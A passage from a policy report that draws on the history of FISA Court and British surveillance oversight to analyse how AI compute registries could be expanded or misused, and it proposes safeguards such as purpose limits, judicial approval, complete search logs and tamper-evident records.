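The delays weaken the argument, because judges meanwhile kept approving the phone program and MI5's warrants based on false information. "Self-correction" also overstates what happened in some of these discoveries, because someone outside the team using the data recognized the problem. Justice Department officials worked out what the NSA's alert list did, Justice Department reviewers established how the FBI's filter worked, and the NSA's inspector general examined the forbidden searches. Internal checks seem to work better when the people doing them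 are separate from the people who benefit from the surveillance.

Self-correction also mainly addresses breaches of existing rules. The NSA could fix its alert list and still collect nearly everyone's phone records.

### The argument that oversight makes expansion lawful

In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014), the law professor Margo Schlanger gives a less favorable explanation for why corrections leave the scope of surveillance unchanged. She describes a system in which surveillance rules have the status of law rather than policy, courts enforce some of them, and lawyers gain power inside the agencies. Officials in this system ask whether they can legally do something, but seldom whether they should.

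Schlanger described the consequences in *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, a Just Security preview of the article. Constitutional law gives the government a good deal of room for error, but officials defend a program's constitutionality as if that made it good policy. The 1978 surveillance act does not require anyone to weigh privacy against the need for foreign intelligence either. It requires the NSA to limit intrusions on Americans only as far as that need allows, so any such need outweighs privacy.

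Compliance work also takes up attention that officials might otherwise give to policy. Of more than a dozen offices working on compliance or civil liberties, Schlanger found only two with a policy role, the privacy board and a new office at the NSA. A court's approval also makes surveillance look legitimate, which makes the surveillance harder to change through politics. Schlanger still credits legalism with correcting the lawlessness of surveillance before the late 1970s, and accepts that judges have a real but limited effect.

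Jennifer Granick took a harsher view in Just Security's *The Surveillance State’s Legalism Isn’t About Morals, It’s About Manipulating the Rules*. Her charge of manipulation fits the government's 2006 reading of "relevant" better than it fits the NSA's confusion about its own alert list. Nobody fully understood that system, which is enough to explain the confusion without bad faith.

Schlanger's account matches a pattern in the table. Overseers knew in advance about three expansions, or had to approve them, and all three went ahead: phone records in 2006, drug trafficking in 2024 and MI5's bulk collection. In the phone records case, the question of whether the government could collect the records had displaced the question of whether it should. Judge Walton questioned the program's value in 2009 but let the collection continue, partly because the court had already found it lawful.

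But legal rules sometimes did more than legitimize surveillance. They gave Judge Bates grounds to reject the NSA's handling of bundles in 2011, and they gave Judge Collyer leverage before "abouts" collection ended. Schlanger's argument also applies less to the drug-trafficking expansion, because elected lawmakers had openly decided that agencies should have the power. A court that blocked the expansion merely because the judges disagreed with it would have been taking over Congress's job. The criticism is strongest where judges secretly approved a new reading of an old law, because neither the judges nor the public had decided whether the program was worth having.

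### The argument that outsiders must raise the alarm

Political scientists have another explanation for why the phone program survived court supervision but not publicity. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, divided congressional oversight into "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, lawmakers take the initiative and check a sample of an agency's work for violations. Fire alarms are rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violations and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mainly on fire alarms.

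They were writing about Congress in general, so the claim that surveillance oversight works *only* when outsiders raise an alarm goes further than theirs. The history of American intelligence gives this stronger claim some support. Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003) traces the modern system to an alarm raised by newspapers, which reported in 1974 that the CIA was spying inside the United States. Congress responded by investigating, setting up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, creating the FISA Court.

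The phone records program is the best modern example of a challenge that began outside the oversight body. Court supervision left the collection intact, and the Snowden leak set off the events that ended it. In Britain, a lawsuit by Privacy International produced the first ruling against the bulk collection that earlier commissioners had known about. The Northern Ireland inspections missed the 2018 operation against journalists, which the journalists' tribunal case brought to light.

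The people affected by secret surveillance don't know about it, so alarms are especially hard to raise. In an interview with Good Authority, the political scientist Amy Zegart said that Congress can usually rely on think tanks and interest groups to fill gaps in its knowledge, but that secrecy prevents this for intelligence. Congress's own patrols are also weak. Intelligence ranks near the bottom of congressional oversight subjects for hearings and staff, according to *"Eyes on Spies," by Amy B. Zegart*, a review of her book (Anderson 2011). Members cannot tell voters much about the work, and they risk blame for any controversial program they were told about.

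Outsiders who suspect a problem may struggle to prove it. The Cato Institute (2026) sought the FBI's records of Section 702 violations. Three days before Section 702 was due to lapse, the institute reported that the FBI expected to release the first 128 pages in mid-August. As The American Prospect noted, the public learned about the FISA Court's 2026 objection to filter tools from a *New York Times* report on April 9. That was about three weeks after the ruling.

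Oversight sometimes worked without outside pressure. Bates forced changes to upstream collection in 2011, before the Snowden leak, and the UK Commissioner made agencies give judges better information about stored messages without any outside complaint. The FBI's exigent letters came to light through a file review that Congress had ordered, which is close to "police patrol" oversight. These checks dealt with particular practices. Outsiders mattered more when the question was whether an entire program should continue, and even then they usually needed a court or an expiring law to turn publicity into a limit on the program.

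### The dispute over the FISA Court's approval rate

Critics often call the FISA Court a rubber stamp because it rejects so few requests. From 1979 to 2012, agencies submitted 33,900 requests and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%, according to Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*

The court answered with its own count in a letter to Congress in October 2013. Walton (2013) reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July through September had involved substantive changes, excluding typographical corrections, because of the court's questions or actions. The approval rate, by contrast, covers only final applications. Walton believed the three months were typical, but acknowledged that deciding what counted as a substantial change, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call".

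The choice of starting point makes a large difference. According to Lawfare, the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013, and the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2%.

The latest figures have a similar gap. The Department of Justice (2026) counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025. The court approved collection in all 250 that requested electronic surveillance, and modified the proposed orders in eight. The courts' own count starts with 257 proposed applications:

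| Outcome in 2025 | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The government did not get exactly what it first proposed in 39% of cases, up from about 26% in 2023–2024. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have submitted weaker drafts, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

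Clarke argues that even a strict court would approve nearly every application. Applications take time and losing is embarrassing, so the government has reason to file only those it expects to win. Its lawyers know from experience what the court will accept, and judges indicate how they plan to rule before the final application. Other one-sided proceedings have similar results. From 1968 to 2012, courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. Clarke concedes that those courts may also be too lenient, but in that case the problem is one-sided hearings in general. One difference is that defendants can usually challenge ordinary wiretap evidence at trial.

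The figure cited by the court's defenders is also weak evidence. Law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the 2013 figure was "practically useless" without more information about what the court was pushing back on. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that the court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could suggest either close scrutiny or an overly close relationship.

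In March 2026, James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the FISA court, said that the court required changes to about 20% of applications (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). Judges might ask, for example, how the government knew that a target, rather than his wife, would use a particular computer. Such questions protect people from mistaken surveillance, but they do not test how far a surveillance power should extend.

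Neither the approval rate nor the rate of changes measures how well the court checks the expansion of surveillance. An order for most of the country's phone records counts as one approval, just like an order for one suspect's records. The law requires the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, to list how many applications the judges granted, modified or denied, but not what they changed. Both rates also leave out surveillance that never reaches the court. In 2025, the FBI made 29,203 requests through national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval.

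## AI compute registries and how their use could widen

A compute registry would list companies' hardware rather than people's calls and messages, but officials could still use it for purposes that lawmakers never approved. In December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had a general registry of AI chips, though several laws and pending bills each covered part of the information it would hold.

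### Why regulators look at computing power

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Regulators usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and a common threshold is 10²⁶. Nvidia's H100 chip, which many proposals use as a unit, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Running at 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s would take almost four months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

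A project of that size is hard to hide. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that authorities can detect and count computing power, and deny people access to it, much more easily than they can control data or algorithms. A few companies also dominate the supply of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced chips in 2023, so a government could register chips where they are made.

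A registry would still miss some training runs. A developer can evade it by spreading training across several sites, though this takes more hardware than a single cluster and is therefore difficult if the registry covers most chips. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer methods let developers combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones and cross a threshold without the regulator noticing. A regulator worried about this would have good reason to ask for records of smaller clusters and older hardware too.

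### Early proposals and their limits on use

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to check that nobody was secretly training a large model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model they were training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of the training. Authorities would also track chip sales so that no one could build up a large unregistered stock. Shavit wanted the system to leave consumer devices alone and to keep developers' models, data and training settings confidential.

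In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Heim proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer checks for cloud companies. The companies would verify the identity of customers who rented very large amounts of computing power and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim wanted an adjustable threshold that would exempt developers not working on the most advanced models. Sastry and colleagues also wanted to exclude small-scale computing. They warned that controls on computing could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommended regular reviews and procedural safeguards.

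These proposals protect privacy mainly by limiting who has to register and what inspectors can see. Those limits help less if a government keeps the same records but changes how it uses them. For example, Shavit's method could hide a model's contents from an inspector, but the government would still have a list of chip owners.

### What a registry could reveal

The possible entries in a registry differ greatly in sensitivity. This ranking runs from the least revealing to the most:

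| Entry | What an official could learn |
|---|---|
| Chip serial number | Whether a particular chip is accounted for |
| Cluster size | How large a model someone could train there |
| Owner | Which company controls that capacity |
| Site | Where to send inspectors |
| Customer identity | Who rents the chips, including small firms and researchers |
| Type of workload | What the customer is doing, and when |

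The order depends partly on how detailed each entry is. The research center CSET estimates that Nvidia's tracking tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That can often show which country a chip is in but not which building. The address of a large data center may reveal little, because large data centers are conspicuous anyway.

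Adding customers would change the registry more, because it would then cover people and firms that never registered and may not know they are listed. If a startup rents 3,000 chips from a cloud company, a list of owners and sites would show only the cloud company. A list that included customers would show the startup too. If the registry also showed that the startup had switched from training a model to running one, an official could guess that a product launch was near.

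*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each chip's owner, location, transfers and declared purpose, and letting auditors review logs of how a data center used its chips and who entered the building. The chip registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would record only ownership and location, and owners would update it after each sale.

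### What exists and what is only proposed

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement that resembled a registry. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about the largest models they were training and about any very large computing cluster they acquired, including its location and total computing power. Models trained mainly on biological data had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

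The first American requirement to report AI computing power was itself a new use of an old law. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, which was written in 1950 to secure supplies for the military.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. That rule was also unfinished when Biden left office. A California bill would have required operators of very large clusters to collect customers' identities and payment details, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

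A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may lead companies to collect customer identities. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chip sellers and data centers can follow the rule only if they know who the customers are, but it does not create a central list of customers.

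Other laws apply to developers of large models. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI safety laws, which a draft federal law would override, according to Roll Call. California's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

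The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would require developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. Its main duties would apply to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Regulators could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which would help keep the law from covering more firms as computing gets cheaper. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a separate Senate bill that would create a public registry of frontier models, defined by their capabilities instead of computing power.

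The proposal closest to a compute registry is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. The department could require almost anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding exported chips to supply this information. It could accept on-site audits, company statements or location signals from the chips as evidence that nobody had diverted them.

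A House committee approved the act 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but Congress had not released the final text by December 4.

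The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, said the company's representatives privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia had put nothing in writing. Nvidia later decided to require such tracking from some of its own customers, which makes his account more believable.

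Draft treaties would go beyond record-keeping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let owners keep their chips and use them for permitted purposes, but only inside monitored facilities. Large data centers could qualify if they were secure enough, while owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into shared monitored facilities.

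The thresholds in these laws and proposals use different units, so the table converts them to H100 chips. It converts electricity thresholds using the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a megawatt supports about 1,000 H100s.

| Threshold | Source of the threshold | Status | Approximate H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | EU duty to notify | In force | 25,000 chips for 12 days |
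| 10²⁶ operations | California law | In force | 25,000 chips for 116 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | FRONTIER Act | Proposed | 25,000 chips for 116 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2023 order, for models | Revoked | 25,000 chips for 116 days |
| 10²⁰ operations a second | 2023 order, for clusters | Revoked | 100,000 chips |
| 1 megawatt | Data center registry | Research proposal | 1,000 chips |
| 25 megawatts | Senate bill on data center disclosure | Proposed | 25,000 chips |
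| 50 megawatts | House bill on environmental reporting | Proposed | 50,000 chips |
| Under 1,000 H100s | Draft treaty, clusters that must move | Research proposal | Under 1,000 chips |
| Over 10,000 H100s | Draft treaty, sites that may convert | Research proposal | Over 10,000 chips |

### Reading "security" more broadly

If a registry's purpose is vague enough, officials could expand it without changing the law. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required the Commerce Department to look for additional chip mechanisms that could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate. It also called for a study of ways to verify workloads. Commerce could have moved from checking a chip's location to checking what it was used for, and cited almost any foreign policy goal as the reason.

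The U.S. House amendment narrowed the act considerably by dropping both of these provisions. But it still allows Commerce to seek improvements that "ensure United States technology leadership". An official could argue that this covers watching foreign companies that compete with American ones but have broken no rule.

The amendment's limits are also looser than they look. It provides that nothing in its text directs Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States or to require a remote kill switch. Commerce therefore has no duty under the amendment to do either, but is not clearly forbidden to. In context, the record covers only exported chips, and a court would probably read it that way. But the clause that creates the record does not mention exports, while the clause before it does. Reading the record to cover domestic chips would be similar to the generous reading of "relevant"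 that government lawyers used to justify the phone records program.

A regulator could adapt the argument about "relevant" to compute registries. Developers can hide a large training run by spreading it across small clusters, so the regulator might claim that every small cluster is relevant to finding hidden runs.

A judge might never review a new interpretation of how the registry may be used, since Commerce would not need a court's approval to search its own registry. Commerce also may not be the department that decides the registry's purpose. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said the November rule on remote access was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

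### New uses added by Congress

Congress could openly add purposes to a registry, as it did when it extended Section 702 to the drug trade. Lawmakers already want similar data for reasons unrelated to security. A November 2026 bill would require large AI data centers to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Senate's data center bill would require facilities to disclose their water and electricity use, publish the results and override confidentiality agreements that prevent disclosure.

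That bill would also deny a tax break to many AI data centers without a green-building certificate. According to King & Spalding, a facility would count as an AI data center if at least 20% of it were used for AI, but the bill does not specify how to calculate that share. A registry of chips and workloads could help tax inspectors work it out, so Congress might reasonably give them access.

Other agencies could make similar requests. Immigration officials might want the names of foreign researchers who use a university's cluster, and copyright enforcers might want to know which companies trained large models and when. The registry would be less useful to the copyright enforcers, because a record of a training run does not show which books or pictures the model learned from. Lawmakers could fix that by requiring companies to list their training data, and the registry would then contain much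 more sensitive information.

Some of these uses would be good policy. Companies could also file a single report instead of sending the same facts to several agencies. But a registry that companies had accepted to prevent dangerous AI or smuggling would have become a general source of information about their business.

### Searches outside the rules

Even if the law stayed the same, staff could search a registry for reasons the law did not allow. A Homeland Security employee, for example, used purchased location data to track coworkers. With a compute registry, staff would more often be tempted to search for commercial reasons. A sudden increase in the chips a company rents could suggest a new product or a major contract before investors know about it. An employee could use that information to trade shares or pass it to a competitor.

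Officials might also search the registry for political reasons, looking up a company whose founder had criticized the government, or a nonprofit that was renting chips to investigate a federal agency. As with the FBI's searches for Americans, such misuse could spread gradually if supervisors did not ask for reasons. It could also go unnoticed if the registry let staff sort chips by customer without leaving a record, the same gap that the FBI's filter tool created.

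### Getting the data from companies instead

An agency may not need a government registry if companies already hold the same information. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Faisal reported that the software can track chips for US government audits.

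Nvidia has a legitimate reason to collect this data, since smuggled chips expose it to penalties and political attacks. But limits that Congress places on Commerce's records would not automatically apply to Nvidia's. An agency that could not search the government's registry might buy Nvidia's data or ask for it.

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits what phone companies may give the government, also covers companies that offer computer processing to the public. It probably prevents an agency from buying a cloud company's customer list directly. It may not cover a chip maker's tracking data, or a market research firm that has obtained the same information. Agencies got phone location data through such intermediaries.

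### Where the comparison with communications surveillance is weak

Most people whose phone records the NSA collected did not know about it and had no practical way to object. The owner of a large data center, by contrast, would know about the registry because it would have to file entries. It would also have lawyers and could challenge an unreasonable demand in court, as Yahoo did with surveillance directives in 2007. Companies can also fight a law before it passes. Nvidia lobbied in 2025 to remove an earlier chip bill from the defense package, and Senator Jim Banks said it had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists, Faisal reported.

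This protection is uneven. A company that needs export licenses from Commerce may hesitate to sue it over a registry. Cloud customers may never learn that an official has searched for them, and the cloud company has less reason to object if the search does not affect its own business. A company's interests can diverge from its customers', as with Nvidia, which fought chip legislation but now requires some customers to accept tracking under a new policy.

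A registry would also contain no messages, so it could not reveal someone's relationships, illnesses or conversations with a lawyer. An official who saw only an owner and an address would learn far less than an analyst reading an email, but that difference would shrink as the registry added details of customers and workloads. Phone metadata contained no conversations either, yet it revealed a great deal about people because it showed their activity over time. Detailed logs of computing use could reveal a great deal about companies and research groups in the same way.

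A compute registry may also have far fewer entries. A registry with a one-megawatt threshold might cover thousands or tens of thousands of data centers, based on estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Even the NSA's reduced phone program covered millions of phone numbers. Inspectors could realistically check every data center entry, while the inspector general reviewing the FBI's letters had to rely on a sample. A registry of individual chips would be far larger, because manufacturers produce millions of chips a year.

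Removing names from the registry would hide very little, though, because there are so few large operators. Anyone who follows the industry could identify the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster from its size and region alone.

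## An oversight design for a narrow compute registry

Congress could draw on the failures of earlier surveillance programs to write a registry law that makes secret expansion difficult. The law would do this mostly through nine rules, ranging from a closed list of purposes to job protection for the overseers. Each rule has a weakness that Congress should plan for when drafting the law.

### A closed list of purposes and few records

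The statute should name the registry's purposes and forbid all others. Two would be enough for a narrow registry: finding AI chips that smugglers have diverted to barred buyers, and checking whether developers have reported training runs above a legal threshold. The list should avoid words that can be interpreted broadly. Government lawyers stretched "relevant" to cover nearly every American's phone records, and the purposes on British bulk warrants are so broad that new uses rarely fall outside them.

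A closed list also fails if an agency can get the same data elsewhere, as ICE did when it bought phone location records. The ban should apply to bulk data about companies' chips whether it comes from the registry, a chip maker or a data broker. It would be awkward to draft, because officials must still be free to read public information such as a press release about a new data center.

The registry should also hold little data. For those two purposes, it needs each cluster's owner and site, and the number and type of chips. It does not need customers' names or descriptions of workloads, which are the most revealing entries. Without them, however, investigators could not tell from the registry that a barred company was renting chips from a legitimate owner, and would have to ask the owner about a particular case.

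A debate in Canada shows how demands for records can grow. Bill C-22 would require communications companies to be able to answer warrants and to keep certain metadata. The law professor Michael Geist points out that the government's first version of the plan did not include metadata retention, but the bill's Senate sponsor now calls it essential (Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*). In November, a Senate committee rejected an amendment that would have limited retention to data the companies already collect. A registry law could adopt that limit by requiring companies to report only facts they already record.

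The registry office should delete each entry after a fixed time, perhaps two years, unless a judge orders it to keep the entry for an open smuggling case. Deletion can fail without anyone noticing, as happened at the FBI because of a faulty update, so inspectors should search the database for expired records themselves.

### Independent approval of any new use

The FISA Court heard only from the government in the 2006 phone records case, but two amici took part in the drug-trafficking case. A registry law should require a judge's approval for any new use, with an advocate to argue against it. The judge could decide whether a use fits the statutory list but could not add to it.

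A registry law could use plainer triggers than the FISA Court's amicus rule, which leaves the judges to decide when a legal question is new. The agency would have to apply whenever it wanted to share data with another agency, add a field, introduce a search tool or match the registry against an outside list. An official could still disguise a new use as an old one, so inspectors would also need to check the searches that officials run.

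Canada and the Netherlands already have reviewers who can block intelligence activities in advance. In Canada, ministers authorize certain work by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and the Communications Security Establishment, which collects foreign intelligence. An authorization takes effect only if the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, finds the minister's reasons reasonable. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) covers 58 authorizations from 2021 through 2025. The commissioners approved 48 in full, eight in part and one with conditions, and refused one outright.

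The current commissioner, Simon Noël, approved 13 of 14 in full in 2025. In the other case, CSIS wanted permission for a new class of acts that would otherwise be crimes. Noël rejected that class because the minister had repeated the law's prohibitions without explaining how they applied. The FISA Court had a similar objection to the first set of drug-trafficking rules that year.

In the same application, CSIS hinted at a new legal interpretation under which it might infringe constitutional rights if it could justify doing so. Noël said he expected CSIS to keep its stricter interpretation until it presented a detailed case for changing it. A registry judge should take the same position, so that a new interpretation cannot take effect just because nobody noticed it in the paperwork.

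The Dutch review board, known as TIB, handles far more cases. It has two members with judicial experience and one technical expert. After a minister lets an intelligence service use an intrusive power such as hacking, the board must normally approve the decision before the service can begin. In 2025, it ruled 206 of 4,615 requests (4.5%) unlawful, up from 3.6% in 2024. The services later won approval for revised versions of nearly 70% of the rejected requests, while 60 requests (1.3% of the total) remained refused.

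British judicial commissioners refused a far smaller share of requests in 2024, but the Dutch board is not necessarily stricter. Avoidable carelessness, such as missing information, led to more than a quarter of the Dutch refusals for the civilian service and about 15% of those for the military one. The British commissioners often ask an agency to fix such problems before they decide.

Other Dutch refusals are more relevant to a registry. The services often wanted to use their powers on people or companies they did not suspect, to learn about a suspect. The board applies a stricter proportionality test to these requests. Nearly every company in a compute registry would be in the same position.

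Reviewers in both countries still depend on what the government tells them. Canada's commissioner has no right to see documents covered by Cabinet confidentiality, even if the minister relied on them. In 2025, the Dutch Council of State annulled one of the board's refusals because the board had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the service would reduce the data.

### Changes to the Dutch overseers' powers

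An oversight body can also lose binding powers. A temporary Dutch law that took effect in July 2024 removed the need for the board's prior approval of several surveillance powers in some investigations. For some of those powers, the inspection body CTIVD instead gained binding authority to intervene during and after an operation. The law also let ministers appeal against the board's decisions. The services used the law for only 1.5% of their requests in 2025, but the board reported that the possibility of appeals forced it to write much longer decisions and strained its small staff.

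A draft law published in 2026 would merge the two overseers. Both had asked for a single body, but in a joint statement (CTIVD, 2026) they objected that the draft would widen the services' powers while reducing or delaying independent review. The cabinet called the planned oversight "robust", according to Nieuws.nl's *Zorgen in Kamer over toezicht AIVD en MIVD-wet* (2026).

Bert Hubert, a former overseer, gives a harsher account in *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet* (2026). He writes that the merged body would have 30% fewer members and would have to judge each request without using what it knew about earlier problems. In 2025, the board rejected a hacking request because it knew of technical risks that the military service had not described. If Hubert's reading is correct, the new body might have to ignore such knowledge. A registry law should expressly allow the judge to consider an agency's record.

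Sources also disagree about whether the same body should approve surveillance and inspect it. OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights office, cites guidance that the two jobs should be separate. The Dutch overseers want to combine them so that the people who approve a power can see how agencies use it. Britain's combined office benefited from this when it noticed that requests for stored messages were returning years of data. But an office that has approved a use may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

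A registry could keep the judge and the inspectors separate, as long as the inspectors report directly to the judge. The FISA Court had no such arrangement in 2016, so it had to wait for the government to tell it what the NSA's inspector general had found.

### Complete search logs and the arithmetic of audit

The registry should automatically log every search, including who ran it, when, why and which entries they saw. Inspectors should read this log directly instead of relying on the agency's summaries. Each employee needs a separate account, because shared passwords at Homeland Security made it hard to tell who had searched location data.

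Inspectors who read a random sample of searches will miss misuse if every search in the sample is proper. If a share *p* of all searches is improper, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for a sample of *n*, so the chance that the sample contains at least one improper search is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Improper searches | 100 read | 300 read | 3,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the log | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
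| 0.1% of the log | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| Missing from the log | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a share *p* of searches is improper, inspectors need to read about 3/*p* searches for a 95% chance of finding at least one improper search. This assumes they recognize every improper search they read. If 1% of searches are improper, but staff write such plausible reasons that inspectors recognize only half of them, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of exposing the problem instead of 95%.

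Unlogged searches do more damage. If staff run 10,000 searches a year and 100 are improper, a random sample of 300 will very probably include at least one improper search. If 90 of the improper searches go through a filter that leaves no record, the log contains only ten improper searches among 9,910, and the same size of sample has about a 26% chance of including any. The compliance rate calculated from the log rises from 99% to 99.9%, although staff behavior has not changed.

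Inspectors should run test searches through every tool, including filters, sorting functions and exports, and check that each search appears in the log, because reading more of the log cannot reveal searches it didn't record. Such a test would probably have exposed the FBI's filter.

Inspectors of a narrow registry might be able to review every search instead of a sample. If staff ran 5,000 searches a year and an inspector spent ten minutes on each, reading them all would take 833 hours, about half of one person's working year. The Justice Department already has to audit more than 5,000 FBI searches for information about Americans each year.

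### Hashed entries and tamper-evident logs

Software can enforce some of these limits. A registry could store hashes instead of names or serial numbers, but someone could still recover the originals by guessing. A hash function turns each name or number into a fixed-length code that nobody can directly reverse. If serial numbers have 13 digits, though, there are only 10 trillion possibilities. A computer that tests 10 billion a second could try them all in about 17 minutes and match the results to the registry. Company names would be even easier to guess.

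A keyed hash is stronger than an ordinary one because nobody can test guesses without the secret key. If the court's staff held the key, the agency could not match a new list against the registry without their help. The method can't prevent misuse if the key holder approves every request.

With private set intersection, two organizations can compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Google released software for a version of this in 2019. Investigators could use the technique to check a list of suspected smugglers against the registry without seeing the rest of it. The technique would work just as well on a list of the president's critics, so someone still has to approve the list.

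Tamper-evident logs are a more mature technology. Each entry contributes to a running code, which the registry office would regularly send to inspectors. If someone later changed or deleted an entry, the log would no longer match the codes the inspectors hold. Chrome and Safari already rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates. Such a log can reveal an altered record but not a search that the system never recorded. The database should therefore return results only after it has written the log entry.

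These tools exist, but a compute registry would need to combine them. Location tracking, which Nvidia already offers, helps establish where chips are but does not limit what officials do with that information.

### Stop orders, notice and publication

ICE could lawfully reject the inspector general's advice to stop using purchased location data. If registry inspectors found misuse, they should be able to take it to the judge that day, and the judge should be able to order the agency to stop. The order should also require deletion of the data, including copies that other agencies hold. The log would need to record every export so that the judge could tell where those copies were.

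Judges may hesitate to use this power on a program that is already running, as Judge Walton did with the phone records in 2009. In 2025, the Dutch board expected to reject the renewal of a long-running operation under the temporary law. It suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law instead, then approved that application so the operation could continue. Hubert says the Dutch draft would go further and prevent the new overseer from stopping important operations. A registry law should not include an exception for important operations.

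Companies also need to know when officials have looked them up. The ACLU could challenge the phone records program only because a leak showed it covered Verizon's customers. Each registrant should receive a yearly statement of how often officials viewed its entry and why, and prompt notice of any search a judge found improper. Estonia already lets residents see online which public bodies have looked up their records in many state databases. A judge could delay notice during a smuggling investigation, but only for a fixed period.

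Registrants should be able to sue over misuse, but this right would be weaker than it sounds. Some companies depend on Commerce for export licenses and might be reluctant to sue it. A company that did sue might also struggle to show that it was harmed when an official looked at its entry. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even if a statute grants a right to sue.

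A registry law should require the government to publish legal interpretations by a deadline, with a consequence for missing it. The government kept the FISA Court's March 2026 opinion secret long after the legal deadline for releasing it, and could still continue the surveillance the court had approved. Under a registry law, an approval could lapse if the government did not publish the reasoning within, say, 60 days. Officials who wanted to keep relying on the approval would then have a reason to publish. The judge should approve any redactions, since an agency could otherwise black out the part that mattered.

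### Expiry and empty seats

The registry's authority should expire every few years unless Congress renews it, as Section 215's did. If the registry law lapses, searches should stop immediately, which would avoid the weakness of Section 702's transition clause. The office could keep the data sealed for 90 days in case Congress acts late, and then delete it.

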